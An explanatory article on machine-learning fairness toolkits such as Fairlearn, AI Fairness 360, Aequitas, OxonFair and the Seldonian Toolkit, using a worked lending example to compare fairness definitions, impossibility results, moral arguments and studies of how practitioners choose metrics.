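# Fairness and safety toolkits with a choice of definitions: how they work, what they guarantee and what their defaults decide

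## What the toolkits contain and the definitions they offer

Fairness toolkits are software libraries that measure whether a machine-learning model treats groups of people differently, change the model so that it treats them more alike, or do both. These models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care. Some toolkits also accept safety limits, such as a cap on how often an insulin pump may push a patient's blood sugar too low. Most toolkits are free Python packages, and the best-known date from 2018 or later.

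A typical toolkit contains several mathematical definitions of fairness, and the developer has to pick one. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 in *AI Fairness 360*. They cite a count of at least 21 definitions in the research literature and warn that different definitions produce entirely different outcomes. A small lending example illustrates the main ones.

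### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into "approve" and "reject". Most classifiers work in two steps. The model first uses what the lender knows about an applicant (income, debts, past payments) to compute a score that estimates how likely that person is to repay. The lender then compares the score with a decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 gets the loan and one who scores 0.47 does not. With a higher threshold, the lender makes fewer loans to people who will default but refuses more people who would have repaid.

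Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on 1,500 loan applicants in two groups, A and B. The groups differ in a sensitive attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that an analyst uses to group people for comparison. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 would repay. The model approves 480 of those 600 and 80 of the 400 who would not repay. Group B has 500 applicants, of whom 200 would repay. The model approves 140 of those 200 and 90 of the 300 who would not repay. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the model's decisions by true outcome. The table below shows its four cells for each group, followed by the rates calculated from them.

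| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 480 | 140 |
| Would repay, rejected (false negatives) | 120 | 60 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 80 | 90 |
| Would not repay, rejected (true negatives) | 320 | 210 |
| Selection rate (approved ÷ all applicants) | 56% | 46% |
| True positive rate (approved repayers ÷ all repayers) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate (approved non-repayers ÷ all non-repayers) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
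| Precision (approved repayers ÷ all approved) | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Real lenders rarely learn what a rejected applicant would have done. The example supposes that this one does.

The model makes both kinds of mistake more often in group B. It rejects 30% of the people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 20% in group A, and it lends to a larger share of those who will not repay. It is hard to tell from the numbers alone whether the second error helps or hurts group B, because a loan that someone cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal.

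### The group criteria

Write $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, and $G$ for the applicant's group. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The lender misses this definition by ten percentage points, with approval rates of 56% and 46%. The formula does not include $Y$, so the result does not depend on who repays. A lender could satisfy it by approving good risks in group A and choosing applicants at random in group B, as long as the approval rates matched.

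Equal opportunity brings the truth in. It requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Here the rates are 0.80 and 0.70. Equalized odds also applies this requirement to people who would not repay, replacing $Y=1$ with $Y=0$ in the equation. The lender fails that part too, with rates of 0.20 and 0.30.

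Predictive parity turns the condition round. It starts from the people the model approved and requires that equal shares of them be truly qualified:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

In group A, 86% of approved applicants would repay, compared with 61% in group B. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of creditworthiness in group B.

Researchers sort these criteria into three families by which variables must be statistically unrelated. Independence means that the decision is unrelated to the group, $\hat{Y} \perp G$, which for a yes-or-no decision is demographic parity. Separation means that the decision is unrelated to the group among people with the same true outcome, $\hat{Y} \perp G \mid Y$. This is equalized odds, and equal opportunity is the part that concerns qualified people. Sufficiency means that the true outcome is unrelated to the group among people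 who received the same decision, $Y \perp G \mid \hat{Y}$. Predictive parity applies this condition only to approved people. The full condition also covers rejected people, of whom 27% in group A and 22% in group B would have repaid. When groups repay at different rates, as these do (60% and 40%), no realistic model can satisfy all three families at once.

All of these criteria compare averages over whole groups, so they can miss unfair treatment within a group. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. AI Fairness 360 measures this with a consistency score, which compares each person's outcome with those of the most similar people in the data. The difficulty is in deciding which features make two people similar. Subgroup criteria apply a group criterion to combinations of attributes, such as age and sex. If a model approves every young man and every older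 woman but nobody else, and the four combinations of age and sex are equally common, its selection rate is 50% for men, women, the young and the old, so checking one attribute at a time shows no disparity.

### Where a toolkit can intervene

A toolkit can enforce a fairness criterion by acting on the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing). In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) describe methods of each kind from the library they maintain. One transforms the input features to remove their linear correlation with the sensitive attribute. Another retrains a model under a constraint, such as an upper bound on the difference between groups' false negative rates. A third leaves the model as it is and finds a separate decision threshold for each group.

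Which of these is possible often depends on what the user can access. Bellamy and colleagues point out that a user who cannot change the training data or the learning algorithm can only adjust the outputs. A lender that buys its scores from an outside firm is in that position.

Bellamy and colleagues also compared the nine methods in the first version of their toolkit on three standard datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test portions 25 times. On US census income data, with race as the sensitive attribute, two data methods improved the fairness measures with little loss of accuracy. One output method, which flips decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group when the model is least certain, also improved fairness but reduced accuracy considerably. Two output methods aimed at equalized odds had little effect on fairness or accuracy. This is weak evidence for a general ranking.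 Results varied far more from split to split on a German credit dataset of only 1,000 records, and the methods could easily rank differently on a lender's own data.

One of the two successful data methods was reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012. It is simple enough to do by hand. Each training record gets a weight that depends only on the person's group and true outcome:

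$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. Suppose the lender trains a new model on the 1,500 applicants above, 800 of whom repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, group A would contain about 533 repayers. It contains 600, so each counts as 533/600, or 0.89, of a record. The 200 repayers in group B count as 1.33 each. Non-repayers count as 1.17 each in group A and 0.78 in group B. With these weights, both groups have a repayment rate of 53%, and the lender trains an ordinary classifier on the weighted data.

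The user never chooses a definition. The formula aims to make group and outcome independent in the training data, which is demographic parity applied to the records, and it has no setting for a user who wants equal true positive rates. Balanced data also does not guarantee balanced decisions, because the new model still receives income, debts and other features that differ between the groups, and may still approve the groups at different rates.

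### Safety limits in the same form

The Seldonian Toolkit makes the user's requirement explicit. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe software in which the user writes each requirement as an inequality with zero on the right-hand side. Their version of demographic parity between men and women is

$$\left| PR_{\text{men}} - PR_{\text{women}} \right| - 0.15 \le 0$$

where $PR$, the positive rate, is the selection rate. The 0.15 is the tolerance: how far a model may miss a criterion before the software counts a violation. For the lender's two groups the left side comes to 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the model passes. With a tolerance of 0.05 the same model would fail.

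A safety constraint limits a measured harm. The software handles it in the same form as a fairness constraint, requiring that the harm minus the limit not exceed zero. Hoag and colleagues give the example of an updated model for an insulin pump, which must cause no more episodes of low blood sugar than the version it replaces. The lender might decide that at most 20% of approved applicants may fail to repay. Of its 790 approvals, 170 go to people who will not repay, or 21.5%. Since 0.215 − 0.20 is above zero, the model breaks the limit even though it passed the fairness test. A fairness constraint needs data on who belongs to which group, because it compares groups. A safety constraint can work without that data by comparing one overall figure with a fixed ceiling or with the old system's record.

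In the Seldonian Toolkit, the user also states an acceptable probability that the inequality will not hold on new data. The inequality and this probability together form a behavioural constraint. Hoag and colleagues concede that some unwanted behaviour is hard to express as a formula, and give the example of a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger.

### The main libraries

Fairlearn began in May 2018 as an open-source project at Microsoft and moved to independent governance in 2021. It can both measure fairness and enforce a criterion the user chooses. For retraining, Fairlearn's *API Docs* list demographic parity, equalized odds, equal true positive rates (also called equal opportunity), equal false positive rates, equal error rates and a ceiling on the average loss of any group. Predictive parity is not on the list, so a user cannot simply select it for enforcement, but can measure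 it with MetricFrame, a general-purpose class that computes any ordinary performance measure for each group. Weerts and colleagues, who maintain Fairlearn, write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and that the right decision is sometimes not to deploy it.

IBM Research released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in 2018 with 71 metrics and nine enforcement algorithms. LF AI, a foundation that supports open-source AI projects, took it on in September 2020 (LF AI, 2020). The current documentation lists 15 algorithms. The library can also examine a dataset before any model exists, which Fairlearn is not designed to do. On the lender's records, it would report the gap between repayment rates of 60% and 40%. IBM recommends the toolkit only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined sensitive attributes, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners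 (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022).

In AIF360, users mostly choose a fairness criterion by choosing an algorithm. Someone who chooses reweighing, for example, has chosen demographic parity, perhaps without noticing. In *OxonFair*, which presents a rival library, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) include a comparison table that marks AIF360 as having no adjustable fairness criteria. This is slightly overstated, because two of AIF360's 15 algorithms, both shared with Fairlearn, accept a named constraint. In the text, they write more accurately that most of AIF360's methods do not let the user select the metric.

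Aequitas started at the Data Science for Social Good Foundation, and its developers described it in a 2018 paper as an audit toolkit. Originally it only measured fairness, and its licence ruled out commercial use. It came with a "fairness tree", a series of questions to help the user choose a suitable metric. Version 1.0.0 added methods for enforcing fairness criteria, and the package is now under the permissive MIT licence. The methods cover all three points of intervention, and some let the user choose the criterion. For example, a user can ask for thresholds that give every group a false positive rate of 10%.

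OxonFair, from the University of Oxford, enforces fairness in only one way, by searching over a threshold for each group. The user chooses what to maximise, what to constrain and the value the constraint must reach. These can use any quantity computed from the four cells of the confusion matrix, so the user can require predictive parity or set a floor such as "approve at least 70% of the qualified people in every group". Delaney and colleagues designed it this way because they believe the people who write algorithms are not always the right people to decide policy. Unlike Fairlearn and AIF360, it also supports models that classify images or text.

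Researchers at the University of Massachusetts and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, developed the Seldonian Toolkit. It implements a family of algorithms that Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* traces to a 2019 report in *Science*. The first alpha version of its core library, the Engine, appeared in September 2022. The toolkit enforces constraints and includes a companion library, Experiments, for testing how the resulting models perform. Users can choose one of five ready-made fairness constraints, modify it, or build their own from components such as positive rates and ratios.

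Other packages, including Google's TensorFlow Fairness Indicators, only measure bias. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) found that most fairness tools both detect and mitigate it.

The toolkits vary a lot in how well they are maintained. The dates below for Fairlearn, Aequitas and AIF360 come from a comparison of toolkits, as of June 2026, in Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*. That comparison lists only the 2022 alpha of the Seldonian Engine, but *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*, a package listing, had version 0.8.11 by January 2024, and piwheels' *seldonian-experiments* lists a release of the companion library from the same month. The comparison omits OxonFair. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded a change to OxonFair's code in November 2024, but that doesn't show whether anyone maintains it in 2026.

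| Library | Latest version or change on record |
|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 0.14.0, June 2026 |
| Aequitas | 1.1.0, February 2026 |
| OxonFair | code change, November 2024 |
| AI Fairness 360 | 0.6.1, April 2024 |
| Seldonian Toolkit | Engine 0.8.11, by January 2024; Experiments 0.2.5, January 2024 |

Fairlearn and Aequitas are clearly still active, and Fairlearn has had at least one release every year since 2021. Around September 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page showed more than 21,000 downloads of AIF360 in the preceding month but only one merged code contribution in the preceding year. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, examined about sixty fairness tools on GitHub and found that 53% became inactive within three years.

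Neglecting a toolkit soon causes practical problems because new versions of Python keep coming out. AIF360's documentation lists support for Python 3.8 to 3.11, while Fairlearn now requires 3.11 or later. A developer who wants to run both in one installation, for example to check one library's figures against the other's, can only use Python 3.11.

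## Choosing which definition to enforce

A developer cannot enforce every definition at once, because some of them conflict whenever the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly qualify. For the lender, it is 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

### Why equal error rates give unequal precision

Write $p$ for the base rate, $TPR$ for the true positive rate and $FPR$ for the false positive rate. Approved repayers make up $p \times TPR$ of a group, and approved non-repayers make up $(1-p) \times FPR$. Precision is therefore

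$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times TPR}{p \times TPR + (1-p) \times FPR}$$

Suppose the lender finds a better model for group B, so that both groups now have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Equalized odds now holds exactly. Precision is 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or 86%, in group A and 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or 73%, in group B. The denominators are the selection rates, so the lender approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. It therefore meets neither predictive parity nor demographic parity. The error rates are equal, but a smaller share of group B repays, which lowers both its precision and its selection rate.

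The lender could match group B to group A in other ways. The table below shows what group B's figures would have to be if group A's stayed the same (480 repayers and 80 non-repayers approved).

| Criteria that group B must meet | Repayers approved (of 200) | Non-repayers approved (of 300) | Selection rate | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 160 | 60 | 44% | 0.20 | 73% |
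| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | 160 | 27 | 37% | 0.09 | 86% |
| Equal opportunity and demographic parity | 160 | 120 | 56% | 0.40 | 57% |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | 240 | 40 | 56% | 0.13 | 86% |

The last row is impossible, since group B has only 200 repayers. The two middle rows are possible in principle because equal opportunity fixes only the true positive rate and lets the false positive rate vary. So some pairs of menu options are compatible, but combining them worsens whichever rate the user left out. The top two rows also need a more accurate model for group B than the lender has, because no change of threshold can approve more repayers and fewer non-repayers at once.

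### The impossibility results

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) rearranged the same formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. If base rates differ, a tool with equal precision in both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it never mislabels anyone as high risk.

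In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova (2016), in the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives false positive rates of 45% and 23% and false negative rates of 28% and 48% for Black and white defendants respectively. By the formula above, these figures give a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is close to parity. She also shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty to a sentence, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in the two groups differ by that penalty times the difference in false positive rates. With a one-year penalty, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about 0.22 years more on average than their white counterparts.

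Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in a group who score 0.7, 70% truly qualify, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who truly qualify have the same average score in both groups.
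- Balance for the negative class: people who do not qualify have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A short argument with averages shows why. Let $x$ be the average score of repayers and $y$ the average score of non-repayers, which the balance conditions make the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate. For the lender's two groups that gives

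$$0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4$$

The only solution is $x=1$ and $y=0$, so every repayer scores 1 and every non-repayer scores 0. The argument holds however the scores were produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers.

The three families of criteria also conflict in pairs when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) states the result for each pair. A score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome, and one that satisfies both separation and sufficiency must predict the outcome perfectly. No score satisfies both independence and sufficiency.

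Their main theorem is broader and holds even when base rates are equal. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes any finite checklist of criteria will still fail some other criterion, because there is always another quantity whose average differs. This is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as a certificate of fairness. It is weaker as evidence of actual unfairness, because the theorem counts every statistical difference between groups as a possible violation, including differences nobody would object to.

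### How much a tolerance helps

Toolkits rarely require exact equality, and allowing a tolerance affects whether the three conditions can be met together. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem: if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem leaves open how close to equal the base rates, or how close to perfect the prediction, must be in practice.

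In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that false positive rates, false negative rates and precision could often all match between groups to within five percentage points when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20. They then tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute from five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans. For each combination, an optimisation program searched for a set of people to select that met all three criteria. It found one for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 combinations.

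This result is weaker than it sounds because the program knew everyone's true outcome. The experiment shows that acceptable sets of decisions exist, but a model that has to predict outcomes may not be able to find them, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model. In some cases the criteria held only when very few people were selected. On a diabetes dataset where the base rates of men and women differ by 45 points, for example, they held only when 5% to 10% of patients were selected. When a program selects so few people, the true and false positive rates are both close to zero in every group, so it is easy to keep the gaps between groups under five points.

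The lender's base rates are 20 points apart, and a five-point tolerance isn't quite enough at the lender's level of accuracy. If group A has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, the most favourable rates the tolerance allows for group B are 0.85 and 0.15. Precision in group B is then 79%, almost seven points below group A's 86%. A ten-point tolerance would be enough, and so would more accurate predictions. For example, true positive rates of 0.90 in both groups, with false positive rates of 0.10 in A and 0.05 in B, give precisions of 93% and 92%.

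The theorems also take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which people respond to the decision rule, for example because it changes their incentives to qualify. In that model, a designer can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups face very different costs. This result may not hold for a lender whose approval rule has little effect on whether people repay.

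### The moral case for each criterion

A lender with realistic predictions cannot satisfy every fairness criterion at once, so it needs reasons for preferring one. The main criteria differ in how much they rely on recorded outcomes, how they define merit, and who is harmed by mistakes.

**Demographic parity** ignores recorded outcomes, which is its main advantage when those records are unreliable. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, researchers behind Aequitas, gives the example of a study that uses new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will look more criminal than they are, and any criterion that relies on the arrest records will repeat the error. Demographic parity also suits goods that a society wants to share out in proportion. Chouldechova considers it appropriate for jobs and university admissions,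 where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Requiring equal approval rates ignores merit even when the records are good. A lender that could foresee every default would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and so would violate the requirement. If it raised group B's approval rate to 56% to match group A's present rate, it would make 280 loans to a group in which only 200 people would repay. At least 80 borrowers would default, and they would bear much of the harm from a policy meant to help them.

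**Equal opportunity and equalized odds** define merit by the true outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this kind of criterion, which is that people who behave comparably should receive comparable treatment, whichever group they belong to. Someone in group B who would repay has done nothing to deserve a lower chance of a loan than a similar person in group A. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy both definitions. However, equal opportunity protects only repayers, so a lender could meet it while lending recklessly to non-repayers in one group. Equalized odds also requires non-repayers to have the same chance of a loan in each group.

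Both criteria depend on the outcome being a fair measure of merit. Suppose lenders charged people in group B higher interest, and some of those borrowers defaulted because of it. The data would show that they didn't repay, although they would have repaid on group A's terms. The model could then refuse similar applicants and still satisfy both criteria.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel raised another objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, as well as on how the decision-maker treats people. For example, the same 1,500 applicants could have perfectly calibrated scores of 0.9 for half of group A and 0.3 for the other half, and 0.6 for half of group B and 0.2 for the other half. The base rates would still be 60% and 40%. A lender that approved everyone above 0.5 would treat people with the same risk identically,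 yet its false positive rate would be 12.5% in group A and 33% in group B. To equalise those rates, it would have to approve some people and refuse others with the same chance of repaying, or discard information about group A.

The same example also fails **predictive parity**, with precisions of 90% and 60%. The argument for predictive parity is that a decision should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. Kleinberg and colleagues, writing about calibration, point out that if the same score means different things in different groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently. If approved borrowers in group B default more often, a bank may start charging them more. Rodolfa and colleagues also mention a social harm, since prisoners can see for themselves how often members of each group are wrongly jailed.

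Predictive parity, however, does not count errors that fall on qualified people whom the lender turns away. In group B the lender could approve just 35 very safe applicants, of whom 30 repay. Precision would be 86%, the same as in group A, but 170 of the 200 people who would have repaid would get no loan. Rodolfa and colleagues invent a harsher example. In each of two groups, 10% of prisoners are innocent and 1% of the whole group is wrongly in jail. But one group has only ten innocent people, all of them in jail, while the other has 2,730, of whom 30 are in jail. An innocent person's risk of jail is therefore 100% in the first group and about 1% in the second.

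### Whether a standard menu is enough

In *FairnessLab*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that no standard group criterion is morally appropriate everywhere, and that in some contexts none is appropriate at all. They object that each criterion rests on moral assumptions that the toolkit leaves unstated. Counting approvals, for instance, means valuing a loan equally for someone who repays it and someone who loses their house over it. Corbett-Davies and Goel's example also supports this view, since a policy that many people would call fair fails two standard criteria.

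An explicit choice is easier to challenge than a hidden one. A regulator or a rejected applicant can dispute the claim "We enforced equal opportunity with a tolerance of 0.05", but has no such claim to dispute when someone set a threshold by feel. Hertweck and colleagues make this argument for their own tool, saying that a report listing every choice and its justification lets outsiders examine the assumptions. An ordinary menu shows which criterion the developer chose but doesn't require them to record why, so it is hard to tell whether they chose it carefully or for convenience.

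### The Aequitas fairness tree

The fairness tree first separates concerns about representation from concerns about errors. A user who cares about representation then chooses between selecting equal numbers from each group and selecting equal proportions of each group, which is demographic parity.

A user who cares about errors next considers whether the decision is punitive or assistive. Mistakes in punitive decisions, such as denying bail, mainly hurt people who are wrongly selected, while mistakes in assistive ones, such as granting a food subsidy, mainly hurt people who are wrongly left out. The user then picks the people whose treatment matters most. The table lists the error branches as Rodolfa and colleagues describe them.

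| Kind of decision | Whose treatment matters most | Rate to equalise across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Everyone in the group | Wrongly punished ÷ everyone |
| Punitive | The people punished | Wrongly punished ÷ all punished |
| Punitive | People who deserve no punishment | Wrongly punished ÷ all such people |
| Assistive, help for most people in need | Everyone in the group | Wrongly missed ÷ everyone |
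| Assistive, help for most people in need | The people refused help | Wrongly missed ÷ all refused |
| Assistive, help for most people in need | People in need | Wrongly missed ÷ all in need |
| Assistive, help for only a few | People in need | Helped ÷ all in need |

The last row is the true positive rate, and the row above it is one minus that rate, so if groups are exactly equal on one, they are exactly equal on the other. The two rows can give different results when the user compares ratios. If a small programme reaches 2% of needy people in one group and 1% in another, the shares it misses are nearly equal, at 98% and 99%, but the shares it helps differ by a factor of two. Rodolfa and colleagues sometimes go further and help each group in proportion to its level of need, when they think past injustice caused the difference in need.

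For the lender, take a loan to be assistive, since refusing someone who would repay is the obvious harm. "People in need" then means people who would repay. There are 800 of them and the lender makes 790 loans, so it has enough money to serve most of them. That leaves three possible metrics:

- Wrongly refused people as a share of everyone: 120 of 1,000 in group A and 60 of 500 in group B, or 12% in both.
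- Wrongly refused people as a share of all refusals: 120 of 440 in group A and 60 of 270 in group B, or 27% and 22%.
- Wrongly refused people as a share of all who would repay: 120 of 600 in group A and 60 of 200 in group B, or 20% and 30%.

The first metric shows no disparity, the second shows group A doing worse, and the third shows group B doing worse, though all three use the same 180 refusals. The tree has narrowed the choice to three metrics that give conflicting results on whether there is a problem and whom it affects, so the choice among them depends on the last question.

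The third metric seems the best fit here. A creditworthy applicant has a claim on the lender regardless of the group's size or how many other people are refused, and equalising this rate gives equal opportunity. But someone could reasonably reject the first step, since a default also harms the borrower. Group B does worse on all three punitive measures. Rodolfa and colleagues accept that many real decisions involve harms on both sides. They offer the tree as a way to structure a discussion and do not claim that it leads to one right answer.

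### FairnessLab's questions about consequences

FairnessLab is a web tool that replaces the punitive-or-assistive question with numbers. The user answers six questions:

1. How much does each outcome benefit or harm the decision-maker?
2. How much does it benefit or harm the people affected?
3. Which groups should the user compare?
4. What gives a person a claim to equal consideration?
5. Should the benefits be equal, or follow another pattern, such as doing as much as possible for the worst-off group?
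6. How much of the decision-maker's benefit should give way to fairness?

The tool then computes a fairness score and a score for the decision-maker for many combinations of thresholds, and plots both. The user can see which combinations give the highest fairness score for a given decision-maker score.

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and −0.5 to one who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0. Group A's average benefit is (480 − 40) ÷ 1,000, or 0.44. Group B's is (140 − 45) ÷ 500, or 0.19. If the lender then approves 50 more people in group B, all of whom will default, the approval rates match at 56%. This satisfies demographic parity, but group B's average benefit falls to 0.14.

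Some standard criteria are special cases of equal benefit. If everyone has a claim and every approval is worth 1, whoever gets it, equal benefit is demographic parity. If only people who would repay have a claim, it is equal opportunity. Someone choosing among the standard criteria can use this to see what they would have to believe for a given one to be right.

The drawback is that somebody has to put a number on each benefit and harm. It is hard to settle whether a default is half as bad as a repaid loan is good, or five times as bad, and the answer may vary from borrower to borrower. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that utility-based fairness notions can also be incompatible when they scale people's benefits in different ways.

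### How people choose in practice

Few developers in the available studies worked through questions like these. Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to build a model that would help allocate tutoring to school pupils, and watched 11 of them try Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time while thinking aloud. Most copied code straight from the documentation's examples. Only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply. Seven had planned to predict a number, but five of those switched to a yes-or-no prediction before choosing a definition, because the toolkits support it better.

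The sessions were short, which may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would work the same way in their jobs. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

Practitioners with more experience of fairness methods seem less likely to take a toolkit at face value. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked on hospital data. Ten had no practical experience with fairness methods, and did one task before a toolkit tutorial and one after it. The researchers judged that six of these 10 took the toolkit at face value, compared with four of the nine with some experience and two of the 11 with a lot. Some applied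 every available metric without considering what it meant. Others picked metrics arbitrarily and declared the model satisfactory once the values looked good.

The toolkits also helped the novices, who hardly thought about fairness before the tutorial and afterwards began to discuss disparities and trade-offs between metrics. All ten practitioners who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines judged metrics by the case at hand, while only half of those who had learned mainly through code did. The groups are small and people weren't randomly assigned to them, so more thoughtful practitioners may have sought out those discussions.

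One response is to give the choice to people with more at stake. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether such people understand the metrics. They built FairAware, a dashboard that shows four fairness metrics for a job-recommendation system, and gave it to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. After choosing an attribute such as age, 42 of the 70 (60%) correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Half of the other 28 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", so the success rate may understate how many recognized the disadvantaged group.

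Participants' understanding was much poorer, with a median score of 40% before using the dashboard and 43% after on a test about the metrics and the dashboard. People who spent longer on the tasks were more likely to find the disadvantaged group, but people with higher test scores were not. Human resources employees did no better than job seekers. People who already knew about fairness metrics felt they understood the tool much better, but scored only slightly higher on the test. The dashboard makes it easy to see which group has the worst score, which takes far less understanding than deciding which metric should count. The study shows little about what people could learn over several sessions, because participants used the dashboard for only about 17 minutes.

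When affected people can write their own criteria, many of them want something that is not on the standard menu. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to set criteria for a credit-rating model. Researchers explained eight existing metrics and helped participants turn their ideas into something measurable. The participants produced 47 criteria:

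| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules about which features the model may use, and how much they may count | 18 |
| An existing metric, unchanged | 15 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |

Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric unchanged, 13 concerned attributes without legal protection. For example, one participant wanted equal opportunity for unskilled workers, which a developer working from the usual list of sex, race and age would not have checked.

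The most common type of criterion raises a harder problem. Ten of the 18 rules about features would keep certain information, such as gender, out of the model. Seven of Deng and colleagues' 11 practitioners tried to remove bias in the same way. This is an unreliable way to equalise outcomes, because other features can carry much the same information, and Rodolfa and colleagues warn against assuming that it works. But a person may object to a lender using their gender regardless of the effect on approval rates. None of the group criteria above can express that objection, because it is about how the lender decides. It can also conflict with those criteria, because a lender that sets a separate threshold for each group has to know which group an applicant belongs to.

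These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the sample was only 18 people recruited through one university. The study does suggest that a lender should ask applicants what they object to before showing them a list of metrics. For the choice itself, Rodolfa and colleagues recommend showing people real options instead of abstract definitions. In their illustration, the most accurate model has a precision of 0.75, and one group's rate of wrong selections is 1.3 times the other's. Precision falls to 0.73 when that ratio is reduced to 1.2, to 0.70 at 1.1, and to 0.64 at full equality. Someone who could not define a false discovery rate can still say which of those four models they would accept.

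## Measuring a model against the chosen definition

A lender that chooses equalized odds wants its model to have the same true and false positive rates in both groups. If the rates differ, the criterion alone does not determine how to measure the violation. A toolkit needs a formula for that, and libraries use different formulas, sometimes under the same name.

### One model, several numbers

Demographic parity involves only one rate per group, the selection rate. The gap between groups could be reported as a difference, with group B's rate minus group A's giving 0.46 − 0.56 = −0.10, or as a ratio, with B's rate divided by A's giving 0.82.

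Equalized odds involves two rates, so the software also has to combine two gaps. Group B's true positive rate is 0.10 below group A's, and its false positive rate is 0.10 above. The average odds difference in AIF360 is the mean of the two gaps with their signs:

$$\frac{(FPR_B - FPR_A) + (TPR_B - TPR_A)}{2} = \frac{0.10 - 0.10}{2} = 0$$

According to the current documentation, a value of 0 indicates equality of odds. For this lender that is false. The equalized odds difference in Fairlearn ignores the signs and takes the larger gap:

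$$\max\left(|TPR_B - TPR_A|,\; |FPR_B - FPR_A|\right) = 0.10$$

The AIF360 formula would give a perfect score even to a lender that judged group A well, approving 90% of repayers and 10% of non-repayers, but decided group B's applications by coin toss. The lender would approve half the repayers and half the non-repayers in group B, so the gaps between the groups would be −0.40 and +0.40, which cancel out.

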